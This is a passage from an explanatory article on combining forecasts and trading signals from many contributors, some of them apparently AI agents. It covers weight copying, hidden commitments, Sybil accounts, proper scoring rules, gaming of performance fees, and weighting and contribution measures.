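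A validator who copies the consensus does less work than an honest one and can earn as much or more. Taostats' *Weight Copying* adds that these returns attract other token holders, who delegate their tokens to the copier. The combined score then appears to have broad support, though it may rest on a few validators' work.

The main remedy is a hidden commitment. Typically, the contributor combines its signal with a random secret and submits a hash of the two, a short code that practically nobody can reverse or match to a different signal. It later reveals the signal and the secret, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* describes a version that encrypts the validators' scores for a set period, so copiers can see only old scores.

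Old scores are still useful if little has changed. If a stock ranking has a correlation of 0.95 with the previous month's, someone who copies it a month late still gets most of the current ranking. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) therefore claims that commitments make copying unattractive only under appropriate conditions. A companion paper, Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), proposes an additional penalty for validators who react to others.

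Some evidence suggests that the changes worked. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a staking company as saying that the yield gap between copiers and others had become negligible. But the company partly credited its own product, so this is weak evidence about the effect of commitments alone.

An aggregator also has to prevent contributors from choosing which commitments to reveal. Otherwise a developer could commit to all 1,024 possible sequences of ten market calls and reveal only the one that proved correct. The aggregator should require every contributor to reveal every signal before the outcome is known, and count a missing reveal as a failure.

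### Finding copies without accusing honest contributors

Honest agents that share a base model can produce almost identical signals, so the obvious check for copying, looking for very high correlations, can wrongly flag them. Gençay reports that separate searches with Claude repeatedly selected the same strategy. Models with different names can also give the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

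Comparing many pairs of contributors makes false accusations more likely. A pool of 1,000 contributors has 499,500 pairs. If 20 of them involve copying and 0.1% of the honest pairs exceed the cutoff, the check will flag about 500 honest pairs. Even if it also flags all 20 copying pairs, fewer than 4% of the flagged pairs will involve copying.

Correlation checks also miss some Sybil accounts. The 1,024 accounts that together enter every possible sequence of calls have an average correlation of almost zero, so they look like a diverse pool.

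Submission times can show who might have copied whom, since a copier has to submit second. But if two honest agents use the same model, and one runs at 9:00 every day and the other at 9:05, the second will always look like a copier. A later signal that repeats the earlier one's unusual mistakes, such as a mistyped stock code, is stronger evidence of copying.

Hidden commitments provide a better test of copying. If two signals stop resembling each other once the earlier one is hidden, the later contributor was probably copying. If they remain alike, the contributors more likely share a model or an owner, and timing cannot distinguish between those two explanations.

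An aggregator can check ownership directly by requiring a verified person or company behind each account, though a determined developer can borrow other people's identities. Indirect signs of ownership, such as a shared internet address or cloud provider, can wrongly link colleagues or customers of the same hosting company. If contributors are allowed to declare several accounts openly, the aggregator has less need to guess. TAO Daily's *How Vanta (Subnet 8) Is Building the Infrastructure* describes a trading subnet that admits "entity miners", which operate much like trading firms, alongside individuals.

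Stakes make extra accounts expensive without requiring contributors to reveal their names. If every account must put up $100 and loses it after a wrong monthly call, building one perfect ten-month record from 1,024 accounts costs $102,300. The minimum has to apply to each account, or a developer could divide one stake among all of them. But a rule this strict would also penalize skilled contributors, since someone with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money in about 39% of months.

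The trading subnet has used several of these measures. According to its documentation, *Proprietary Trading Network*, the subnet charges a registration fee of at least 2.5 TAO and eliminates miners who repeatedly copy others' trades. TAO Daily reports that the subnet can also confiscate miners' collateral for breaking rules or performing badly, and that it has destroyed more than 15,000 tokens this way. That total shows that the subnet enforces its rules, but not how many of the penalised miners had cheated.

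An aggregator can often avoid accusing anyone by treating a group of near-identical signals as one contributor when it sets weights and pay, because it then doesn't need to know whether the resemblance came from copying, common ownership or a shared base model. Splitting the group's pay equally would let a copier take half of the original contributor's earnings, so the aggregator could give priority to whoever committed first. An honest latecomer would then earn little, but it would keep its account and could earn more by submitting something different.

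## Scoring and paying contributors so that gaming does not pay

Pay affects whether contributors copy, whether they report what they believe, how much risk they take and how many entries they submit. An aggregator therefore needs a score that is highest, on average, for honest contributors, and a payment rule that preserves the incentive to be honest.

### Scores that reward honest forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is strictly proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting exactly what they believe, and a lower one by reporting anything else. The Brier score has this property. Subtracted from one, so that higher is better, the score for a single forecast is

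score = 1 − (y − x)²

where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes that the probability is p expects a score of

p × [1 − (1 − y)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − y²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when y equals p and negative otherwise. Someone who believes a stock has a 70% chance of rising expects a score of 0.79 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%.

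A small change to the rule can destroy this property. If the aggregator scored forecasts by absolute error, as 1 − |y − x|, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%, and so would exaggerate. For quantities such as returns, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) notes that squared errors encourage forecasters to report the mean, while absolute errors encourage them to report the median. The difference matters for a stock that usually gains a little and occasionally collapses, because its median return can be positive even if its mean is negative.

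### What a first prize does to forecasts

Most forecasting contests give prizes only to the entrants with the best scores. Suppose forecaster A believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and forecaster B believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, A wins only if the event does not happen, which A considers 20% likely. If A reports 95% instead, A wins whenever the event happens, which A considers 80% likely. The exaggeration lowers A's expected score by only 0.0225.

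Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one. Contestants do behave strategically. For example, Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of Kaggle's 2017 contest on the US college basketball tournament, who modelled the games and what the other entrants would probably submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

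In a trading contest, taking extra risk is equivalent to making an extreme forecast. Suppose 1,000 unskilled contributors, each with 10% volatility, compete for the highest one-year return. Each has a 0.1% chance of winning. If one contributor doubles its volatility, its chance rises to about 5%.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Such a rule has only a finite number of possible results, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must lead to the same result. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster wins with probability

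1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

A forecaster cannot influence the others' scores, so they can improve their odds of winning only by raising their own expected score, which requires an honest report. In the example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if they report 80% and a 49.4% chance if they report 95%.

However, the lottery often picks the wrong winner. The best forecaster has a higher chance of winning than anyone else, but in a pool of n forecasters nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, which is 0.2% when n is 1,000. Witkowski and colleagues show that with two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions, no other truthful contest picks the better forecaster more often.

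With many events, they suggest running one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, and forecasters believe that they are, honest reporting remains the best strategy, and the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but slowly. Suppose one of ten forecasters has an average score 0.02 above the rest, and the difference between two forecasters' scores on a single event has a standard deviation of 0.2. Ranking by average score would put the best forecaster ahead of any particular rival with 98% probability after about 400 events. The lotteries would need about 160,000 events to reach the same probability, because nearly all of the variation comes from the random draws. Each lottery also gives every one of the n accounts a starting chance of 1/n, so a party with 100 of the 1,000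 accounts in a pool would win about a tenth of the time without any skill.

An aggregator that can pay everyone does not need a lottery. *Elicitation of probabilities using competitive scoring rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes paying each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average of the others' scores. This keeps the incentive to be honest, and the payments add up to zero, so the aggregator can add a fixed budget on top. But forecasters who score below average have to pay in unless the budget covers their losses.

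Exaggerated forecasts can help the aggregator. Witkowski and colleagues mention a model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. An average of honest forecasts tends to be too cautious when each forecaster knows only part of the evidence, and exaggeration offsets this. But an aggregator can make the same correction itself, and more reliably if it knows that the forecasts are honest.

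### Faking skill by risking ruin

Proper scores give a forecaster no reason to misstate a probability, but a contributor who controls a portfolio can fake skill by choosing which risks to take. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their return histories.

Their working paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), illustrates the trick with a manager called Oz, who starts a fund with $100 million. Oz sells 111 options at their fair price of $100,000 each. Each option pays $1 million if an event with a 10% probability, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, happens within a year. Oz puts all the money, about $111 million, into government bills that pay 4%. If the event does not happen, the fund ends the year with $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. If it does happen, Oz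 owes the buyers $111 million and the investors are left with only the interest.

The fund has a 59% chance of lasting five years without a crash. Oz charges the usual 2% of assets plus 20% of any return above that of Treasury bills. Foster and Young calculate that the expected fees over five years exceed $19 million, even though the options are sold at a fair price and so add nothing to the fund's expected return.

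The trick works for any target. To multiply a fund's value by x relative to a benchmark, the manager chooses an event with a probability of 1 − 1/x and sells options on it at a fair price. Together with the proceeds, a fund worth w can cover options that pay out x × w. With probability 1/x, the event does not happen and the fund keeps the x × w; otherwise, it is left with nothing. To beat the benchmark by 10%, the manager needs an event with a 9.1% chance. The probability of beating it by that much five years in a row is (1/1.1)⁵, or 62%.

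| Excess return each year | Chance of five years without a crash | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Monthly or daily reporting would not lower these chances, since the manager can divide the same yearly risk into smaller bets. The deflated Sharpe ratio would not help either, because the returns show no negative skewness until the crash and the manager may have run only one trial.

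### Fees, clawbacks and penalties

Suppose a skilled manager is certain to beat the benchmark by 10% a year for five years, ending with 1.61 times what the benchmark would have returned. If the contract never takes money from a manager, an unskilled manager who imitates this record earns, on average, at least 62% of the skilled manager's fee. The imitator's fund has an expected final value about 62% of the skilled manager's. Investors therefore pay the imitator at least as much per dollar of expected final value as they pay the skilled manager.

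Paying only at the end does not solve the problem. In one of Foster and Young's examples, the fee is 20% of the total excess return after ten years, during which the benchmark doubles. A manager who fakes an extra 3% a year has a 74% chance of collecting 13.8% of the fund's original value. A clawback, which makes a manager return earlier bonuses after a loss, has the same weakness. It can reduce total pay to zero but not below, so faking still costs the manager nothing.

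Even if managers must invest their own money in the fund, an unskilled manager does not expect to lose on that investment, because the options are a fair bet. A manager could also cancel the risk with trades outside the fund.

Penalties can make an unskilled manager expect to lose money, but they also discourage skilled ones. Suppose each manager must leave $100 in escrow for five years and forfeits it if the fund crashes. An unskilled manager who imitates a skilled one has a 62% chance of earning the fee and a 38% chance of losing the $100, so he expects to lose money if the fee is below $61. But a skilled manager could have invested the $100 privately and earned $61 more than the benchmark. A fee low enough to keep out unskilled managers is therefore too low for skilled ones. Foster and Young prove that this holds for any penalty, provided the unskilled managers are indifferent to risk.

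Two of their assumptions may not hold in a pool of signal contributors. The first is that managers can secretly sell options or take equivalent risks. An aggregator that receives stock rankings and builds the portfolio itself can prevent the sale of options and see every position. A contributor could still favour stocks that usually make small gains but occasionally collapse, such as takeover targets, so the aggregator should check how much each signal would lose if its largest positions failed together.

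The other assumption is that skilled managers could earn the same return on the escrowed money themselves. Many contributors cannot, because they lack the capital, the trading systems or, if the data is obfuscated, the names of the stocks. A skilled contributor with no such alternative would accept a fee of $40 for leaving $100 in escrow, while an imitator would expect to lose about $13, so a deposit can separate the two.

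*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* proposes long-term contracts whose payment dates change with cumulative performance, so that managers have less reason to gamble to look skilled.

### Inflating a Sharpe ratio

Hidden tail risk makes the Sharpe ratio almost meaningless. If an imitator's fund beats government bills by exactly 1% every month, its excess returns have a standard deviation of zero, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite until the fund crashes. Random noise would make the record look more plausible without changing the underlying risk.

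*Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes two other ways to manipulate a performance score. A manager who holds assets that rarely trade can report a loss gradually over several months, which lowers the standard deviation of the reported returns without changing their average. This works only if the aggregator accepts returns that contributors calculate themselves. A manager can also reduce risk partway through the year after a lucky start.

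Suppose an unskilled contributor makes a bet in January that is equally likely to gain or lose 6%. If the bet wins, the contributor holds cash for the rest of the year. The average monthly return is 0.5% and the standard deviation is 1.7%, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0. The size of the win does not affect this ratio, because the average and the standard deviation change in proportion. If the bet loses, the contributor doubles its bets to 12% for the other eleven months, so the early loss has less effect on the final ratio. In those years the ratio averages about −0.2. Over all years it averages 0.4, although every bet had an expected return of zero.

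### A measure that timing and options cannot raise

Rácz presents a measure that Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues designed in 2007 to resist such manipulation:

Θ = 1 / [(1 − ρ) × Δt] × ln{ (1/T) × Σ [(1 + rₜ) / (1 + fₜ)]^(1 − ρ) }

Here rₜ is the return in period t, fₜ is the risk-free rate, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each in years. The parameter ρ, usually between 2 and 4, represents the investor's aversion to risk. If Θ is 4%, the investor should value the record as highly as a riskless asset that pays four percentage points a year more than the risk-free rate.

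With ρ at 3, the formula averages 1/(1 + excess return)² over all periods. A 50% loss raises a period's term from 1 to 4, while a 50% gain lowers it only to 0.44, so large losses count much more than large gains. Each period has its own term, so a lucky January does not change how a February bet affects the average, as it would with the Sharpe ratio.

The table compares the contributor who changes its bets after January with two others, using monthly returns and ρ = 3.

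| Contributor | Average Sharpe ratio | Average Θ |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, with an average excess return of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 2.9% | 0.6 | 4.5% |
| Unskilled, betting 6% every month | 0 | −6% |
| Unskilled, holding cash after a win in January or betting 12% after a loss | 0.4 | −12% |

Changing the bets raises the average Sharpe ratio from 0 to 0.4 but lowers Θ. An unskilled contributor does best under Θ by making no bets, which gives a Θ of zero.

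The measure is manipulation-proof only on average. A contributor who fakes an extra 1% a month has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a crash, with a Θ of about 12% for that year. If the fund crashed to zero, Θ would be minus infinity, so the average is terrible even though most one-year records look excellent. Like the deflated Sharpe ratio, Θ does not reflect losses that have not happened yet.

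Rácz also describes the doubt ratio, which Brown and colleagues proposed in 2010 as a sign of manipulation. It is roughly twice the average excess return divided by the variance, plus one. Among 1,710 hedge funds, Brown and colleagues found 34 with ratios significantly above 150, and other statistical tests also flagged 27 of the 34. The skilled contributor in the table has a ratio of only 13, but it would rise to 120 if the same contributor took a tenth as much risk. An aggregator should therefore scale all signals to the same volatility before comparing them.

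### The value of many free entries

A contributor can also improve its chances by entering many times. The best of 50 independent one-year records with no skill behind them has an average Sharpe ratio of about 2.25. If the aggregator pays for good results and charges nothing for bad ones, each extra entry works like a free option, since it might earn money and cannot lose any.

Suppose the aggregator pays $100 for each point of a one-year Sharpe ratio above zero. An unskilled entry scores above zero half the time and earns about $40 on average, so 50 such entries earn about $2,000. The table shows how four remedies would change these earnings and how they would affect an honest contributor with a single signal whose true ratio is 1.

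| Rule | Expected pay for 50 unskilled entries | Expected pay for one skilled entry | Can extra accounts defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited free entries | $1,995 | $108 | Not needed |
| Cap of five entries per party | $199 | $108 | Yes |
| Entry fee of $50 | −$505 | $58 | No |
| Stake of $200 per entry, with $100 lost for each point below zero | $42 | $100 | No |
| One score for all of a party's entries | $40 | $108 | Yes |

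Entry caps are simple, but they stop a prolific contributor from submitting many good signals, and they work only if the aggregator can tell who owns each account. Scoring a party's entries together also requires knowing who owns each account, but it allows unlimited submissions, because an unskilled party has only one combined record, in which good and bad entries largely cancel out. However, a party with four independent signals, each with a true ratio of 1, would earn about $200 instead of $433. The aggregator could compensate by paying more for high combined ratios.

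An entry fee works no matter who owns the accounts, but it has to exceed the $40 that an unskilled entry earns on average, and skilled contributors pay it too. It also deters only those unskilled contributors who know they are unskilled. Someone who believes in an overfitted backtest will still pay the fee.

With a stake, the skilled contributor pays only when its signal does badly. For the unskilled entries, losses offset gains almost exactly. The remaining $42 arises because losses are capped at the $200 stake but gains are not, so capping gains at $200 would eliminate it. Symmetrical payments also stop anyone from profiting by entering a signal and its exact opposite, since one account loses what the other gains.

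More generally, stakes can reveal hidden search. A contributor who knows that a backtest was the best of 500 has good reason to stake less on that signal. The size of a stake is therefore evidence about the signal, which is one reason Numerai bases its payments on stakes. The evidence is imperfect because the size also depends on how wealthy and how cautious the contributor is. Even with a true ratio of 1, a contributor has a 16% chance of losing money in any one year, and some skilled people will not accept that risk.

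### Can one forecaster pass any test without knowledge?

Instead of paying for scores, an aggregator might admit only forecasters who pass a statistical test. A natural choice is a calibration test, which requires that events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the process can pass such a test, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Alvaro Sandroni and others extended the result to much broader classes of tests. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) reviews this work.

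The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature, which chooses the outcomes:

1. The tester wants a test that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will almost certainly pass, whatever those probabilities are.
2. Suppose nature had to announce its probabilities first. The forecaster could repeat them and pass.
3. In games of this kind, a minimax theorem implies that going second gives no advantage if both players can randomise.
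4. The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy that is likely to pass even without the announcement, against every possible sequence of outcomes.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show that there are tests an ignorant forecaster cannot pass, but that these tests must use predictions contingent on data not yet observed. An ordinary record contains only the forecasts a contributor made after the events that actually happened, not what the contributor would have forecast if the market had crashed in March instead of rising. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), they construct a test that is unlikely to reject a correct forecaster and that an ignorant one cannot reliably pass.

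An aggregator that hosts its contributors' code or AI agents could get such contingent forecasts by running the code or agents on invented histories. If the contributors are people who send only monthly predictions, it would have to ask them for a complete plan in advance, which would be impractical for more than a few months.

The impossibility results are less alarming for an aggregator than they may seem, because they apply to a tester who must pass every correct forecaster and has no prior idea of the true process. They are also about passing a test, which a forecaster can do without making useful forecasts. If the market rises in 60% of months, a forecaster who says 60% every month is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to buy. An aggregator that pays only for improvements over that constant forecast would pay this forecaster nothing.

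### How comparing forecasters helps

With several forecasters, the aggregator can also use their disagreements. Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test groups all the periods in which the forecasters made the same combination of predictions. If one forecaster keeps predicting 40% in the same months that another predicts 30%, at least one must eventually fail the test, because the event cannot happen at both rates in those months.

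A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass the test in the long run, whatever the others do. Feinberg and Stewart prove that if the pool includes such a forecaster, an ignorant one will fail for all but a topologically small set of possible processes, though that set need not have low probability. If nobody is informed, a stricter version of the test prevents two ignorant forecasters from both passing, again with few exceptions, but that version can reject some informed forecasters.

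Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative testing of experts* (2008) uses a simpler comparison. According to Feinberg and Stewart, it multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened and chooses the forecaster with the higher product. Within a fixed time, this method exposes an ignorant forecaster who keeps departing from the truth, but it needs an informed one for comparison and still picks a winner if everyone is ignorant.

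Both tests require a lot of data. If one forecaster says 40%, another says 30%, and the true probability is 40%, the aggregator would need about 360 such months before the observed frequency was likely to show clearly which was right. Comparing the products of their probabilities would take about 130 months, on average, to favour the right forecaster by 20 to 1. Cross-calibration also becomes impractical in a large pool. With ten possible forecasts, two contributors can produce 100 combinations and three can produce 1,000. With hundreds of contributors, the same combination might never occur twice, so the aggregator would have to compare contributors in pairs.

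The stricter version also assumes that ignorant forecasters do not coordinate their random choices. Sybil accounts violate this assumption because one owner can make them all submit the same forecasts, so that they never disagree. Honest AI agents that share a language model pose a similar problem. Such comparisons are therefore most useful between contributors with different owners, data and methods.

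The following table lists the main ways to exploit scores and pay, the traces they may leave, and how an aggregator can respond.

| Exploit | Trace in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating forecasts to win a prize | Events given a 95% chance happen much less often | Pay everyone by a proper score |
| Taking extra risk to win a trading contest | Volatility far above the rest of the pool | Scale signals to equal volatility and pay for more than first place |
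| Hiding tail risk | Steady gains with almost no losses, and a high doubt ratio, but possibly no trace before a crash | Inspect positions and simulate extreme losses |
| Cutting risk after gains and raising it after losses | Volatility that depends on earlier results | Keep each signal's risk constant, or score with Θ |
| Smoothing reported returns | Returns that resemble the previous month's | Calculate returns from market prices |
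| Submitting many entries and relying on the best | Many entries from one party with widely scattered scores | Require a stake for each entry, or score them together |
| Passing a calibration test without knowledge | Accurate frequencies but no improvement on a constant forecast | Pay for improvement over a simple forecast and compare independent forecasters |

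## Weighting the surviving signals

After screening contributors, an aggregator has to decide how much weight to give each signal. If it chooses and combines the signals using the same past returns, selection bias comes back stronger, as in AHL's blend of random return series.

### The best k of n signals

Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, built portfolios from random signals and real US stock returns from 1993 to 2014. He reversed the signals that had lost money, as a researcher looking for predictors would, and added several together. Blends of two signals with t-statistics of 1.5, or of five with t-statistics of 1, looked significant at the 5% level on average, though no individual signal did.

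If k signals have independent returns and equal volatility, the t-statistic of an equal blend is

t of the blend = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ) / √k

Suppose an aggregator has 20 unskilled signals, reverses the losers and keeps the best three. Their t-statistics will typically be about 2.2, 1.7 and 1.5. The blend's t-statistic is their sum divided by √3, or about 3.1. Over five years, these t-statistics correspond to Sharpe ratios of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 for the signals and 1.4 for the blend, even though none of the signals has any skill.

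Novy-Marx calculates that a blend of the best three of 20 signals needs the same 5% significance threshold as the single best of 1,250, a t-statistic of about 4.1 instead of the usual 2. His general rule is that combining the best k of n signals biases a backtest almost as much as choosing the single best of nᵏ. This is because the number of single signals someone must try to reach a given t-statistic by luck grows roughly like exp(t²/2), and the blend's t² is about k times that of a typical selected signal. Multiplying the exponent by k raises the number of trials to the power k.

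The rule describes the growth better than the level, which it overstates. It gives 8,000 for the best three of 20 signals, where the exact figure is 1,250, and 312 million for the best five of 50, where the exact figure is 900,000. An aggregator that never reverses a signal also has about half as many chances to find a good result by luck.

Giving more weight to signals with better backtests increases the bias. If a researcher combines ten random signals, discarding none and choosing only their signs, an equal-weighted blend is as biased as the best of 141 single signals. If the researcher also weights each signal by its past performance, the blend is as biased as the best of 2,690.

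Novy-Marx advises testing each signal's contribution separately, and not trusting a set of signals just because they backtest well together. He does not object to combining signals, since several good ones work better together than alone.

### Equal, past-score, optimised and stake weights

Equal weighting requires no estimates, but it gives the best surviving contributor the same weight as the worst. Weighting in proportion to past scores gives more weight to skilled contributors, but also to lucky ones.

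Optimised weights also account for correlations. For trading signals, they are proportional to the inverse covariance matrix multiplied by the average returns. With 300 signals, the aggregator has to estimate 44,850 correlations, and if it has fewer return periods than signals, it cannot invert the estimated matrix.

An optimiser can choose poor weights even with only two signals. Suppose both have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.9. Over five years, their measured ratios are 1.0 and 0.8, which differ by only one standard error. The optimiser gives the first a weight of 0.28 and the second a weight of −0.10, even though the second contributor is equally skilled. The blend has a backtested ratio of 1.03 but a true ratio of 0.83. Equal weights would have given a true ratio of 0.92.

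Stake weights reflect wealth as well as confidence. If 10 of 100 contributors hold 90% of the money for reasons unrelated to skill, the blend is only as diversified as about 12 equally weighted signals. Capping each stake would help, but someone who can split a large stake among several accounts could evade the cap.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that a simple average of forecasts often beats more sophisticated weighting, a result that Stock and Watson named the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. The review also describes large comparisons in which weights that ignored correlations did better than weights that tried to account for them.

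The usual explanation is estimation error. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that uncertainty in ŵ, the estimated weight on the first of two forecasts y₁ and y₂, adds var(ŵ) × var(y₁ − y₂) to the variance of the combined forecast. An equal average avoids this extra variance but gives up the gain from using the best possible weights, a gain that is small when the forecasts are about equally good. Two other reasons also apply to trading signals. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), the best weights are often close to equal when all the forecasts are weak, and changes in the process being forecast can make old weights wrong.

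Learned weights can outperform a simple mean when there are few weights and plenty of data. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined pairs of language-model forecasters and compared each pair with a stronger model outside the pair. With learned weights, 28.1% of the 1,121 pairs matched or beat the stronger model, compared with 6.2% for the simple mean. Each comparison had only two weights to learn and more than 1,000 questions, half of them used for training. An aggregator with 60 monthly returns and 300 contributors has far less data and many more weights to learn.

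The study's design also somewhat favors learned weights. Peng and colleagues split the questions at random instead of by date, so the training half could contain questions closely related to those in the test half. Their weights also did not have to add up to one, so the rule could correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low as well as choose between models. However, they report that correcting the individual models does not generally explain the gains.

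Averaging does not always help. In a tournament to predict the success of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that every combination of forecasters, including that of the top three models, did worse than the best single model. The models differed greatly in ability, which favours selection over averaging. But an aggregator would have had to identify the best model before the results were known.

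### Shrinking scores towards the pool average

Equal weights ignore the scores and past-score weights take them at face value. Shrinkage, used earlier to revise a starting estimate with a live record, goes part of the way between them. Let m be the average true Sharpe ratio in the pool, τ the standard deviation of the true ratios, and R a contributor's measured ratio over y years. The estimate is

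estimate = m + B × (R − m)

where B is between 0 and 1. A low B misses part of the contributor's real difference from the average, which adds (1 − B)²τ² to the expected squared error. A high B lets in more of the record's noise, which adds B²/y. The sum is smallest when

B = τ² / (τ² + 1/y)

The aggregator can estimate τ by subtracting the variance due to luck from the variance of the measured ratios and taking the square root. If contributors with three-year records have ratios with a standard deviation of 0.7, the variance is 0.49. Luck accounts for about 0.33 of that, and the remaining 0.16 gives a τ of 0.4. If luck accounts for all of the variance, B is zero and equal weights are best.

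Suppose two contributors each have a ratio of 1.2, one over one year and the other over five, in a pool where the average ratio is 0.2.

| Record | B | Estimated true ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 5 years | 0.44 | 0.64 |

For independent signals scaled to the same volatility, the best weights are proportional to the signals' expected ratios. The contributor with five years of history should therefore get 1.9 times the weight of the other, although weighting by past scores would give them equal weight.

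If m and τ are right and the records are live, this estimate needs no further discount for the aggregator having picked a high scorer. It does not correct for a contributor's hidden search. It also gives a new account the pool's average weight, which would reward anyone who opened many accounts. The aggregator can avoid this by using a lower m for newcomers, based on how earlier newcomers performed.

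The table shows the blend's approximate expected Sharpe ratio on new data under each scheme, for a pool of 100 independent signals whose true ratios average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Weights | 1 year of records | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Past score, with zero for negative scores | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Optimised on daily returns | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
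| Shrunk towards the pool average | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Proportional to the true ratios, if known | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Past-score weights take about three years to do as well as equal weights. The comparison puts the optimiser at a disadvantage, because this pool has no real correlations to exploit. Shrinkage has an advantage because it uses the true values of m and τ, but it still gains little over equal weights in the first year.

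### Measuring marginal contribution

Leave-one-out contribution measures how much the blend would lose without a given contributor. It is the value of the full blend minus the value of the best blend of everyone else. A contributor's own score does not measure this loss. The aggregator can also regress the contributor's signal on all the others and score only the residual, the part they cannot explain.

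The two measures agree if value means the squared Sharpe ratio and the aggregator uses the best possible weights. For a signal with ratio S that has a correlation of ρ with the only other signal, whose ratio is S₀, both give

contribution = (S − ρS₀)² / (1 − ρ²)

A near-copy with the same ratio of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.95 contributes 0.03, while an unrelated signal with a ratio of 0.5 contributes 0.25, about ten times as much.

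Suppose A and B submit identical signals with a ratio of 1.0, and C submits an unrelated signal with a ratio of 0.5. The full blend has a squared ratio of 1.25. The table includes the Shapley value, which averages what a contributor adds across every possible joining order.

| Measure | A | B | C | A way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own squared ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | Submit the same signal from more accounts |
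| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Copy a rival to erase its credit |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Add noise to a copied signal so that it looks different |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Copy your own signal |

If two contributors submit nearly identical signals that supply most of a blend's value, both earn nothing under leave-one-out scoring, because removing either one alone doesn't make the blend worse. But if both left because they earned nothing, the blend would lose most of its value. Grouping near-copies before measuring contributions avoids this.

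The Shapley value credits the clones' signal, but it rewards copying. If A opens a second account, three accounts share the credit of 1.00 and A's owner receives two-thirds of it instead of half. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the same example for sellers of data, and Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that the weakness exists whenever extra contributors bring diminishing returns. They compare the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which averages a contributor's addition over every possible subset of the others. Under Banzhaf, A's second account would leave the owner's total at 0.50, and a third would reduce it to 0.375. However, Banzhaf credits need not add up to the value of the blend.

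A newcomer can also earn credit without forecasting anything. If A's signal carries market risk that earns nothing on average, a newcomer who only bets against the market might have a ratio of zero and a correlation of −0.5 with A. The formula gives this bet a contribution of 0.33, more than C's. The hedge is useful, but the aggregator could make it without paying anyone, so it should remove common exposures before measuring contributions.

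The aggregator should also measure contributions on returns that it did not use to set the weights. If it reoptimises the weights and measures contributions on the same five-year record, adding a signal of pure noise raises the blend's measured squared ratio by about 1/5 on average, nearly as much as C's true contribution. A copied signal with added noise raises the measured ratio in the same way.

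Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, applied leave-one-out to language-model forecasts of 113 events. They tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five models. For each model in the best team, they then found the best team without it. Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy, but removing it lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight and 0 is always answering 50%. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. The pattern fits the theory, but Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions and give no confidence intervals.

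### Updating weights as outcomes arrive

An aggregator can also adjust its weights after every outcome. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, describe a simple way to do this. Every contributor starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the aggregator multiplies the weight by a factor that depends on the contributor's loss, such as its squared error:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss)

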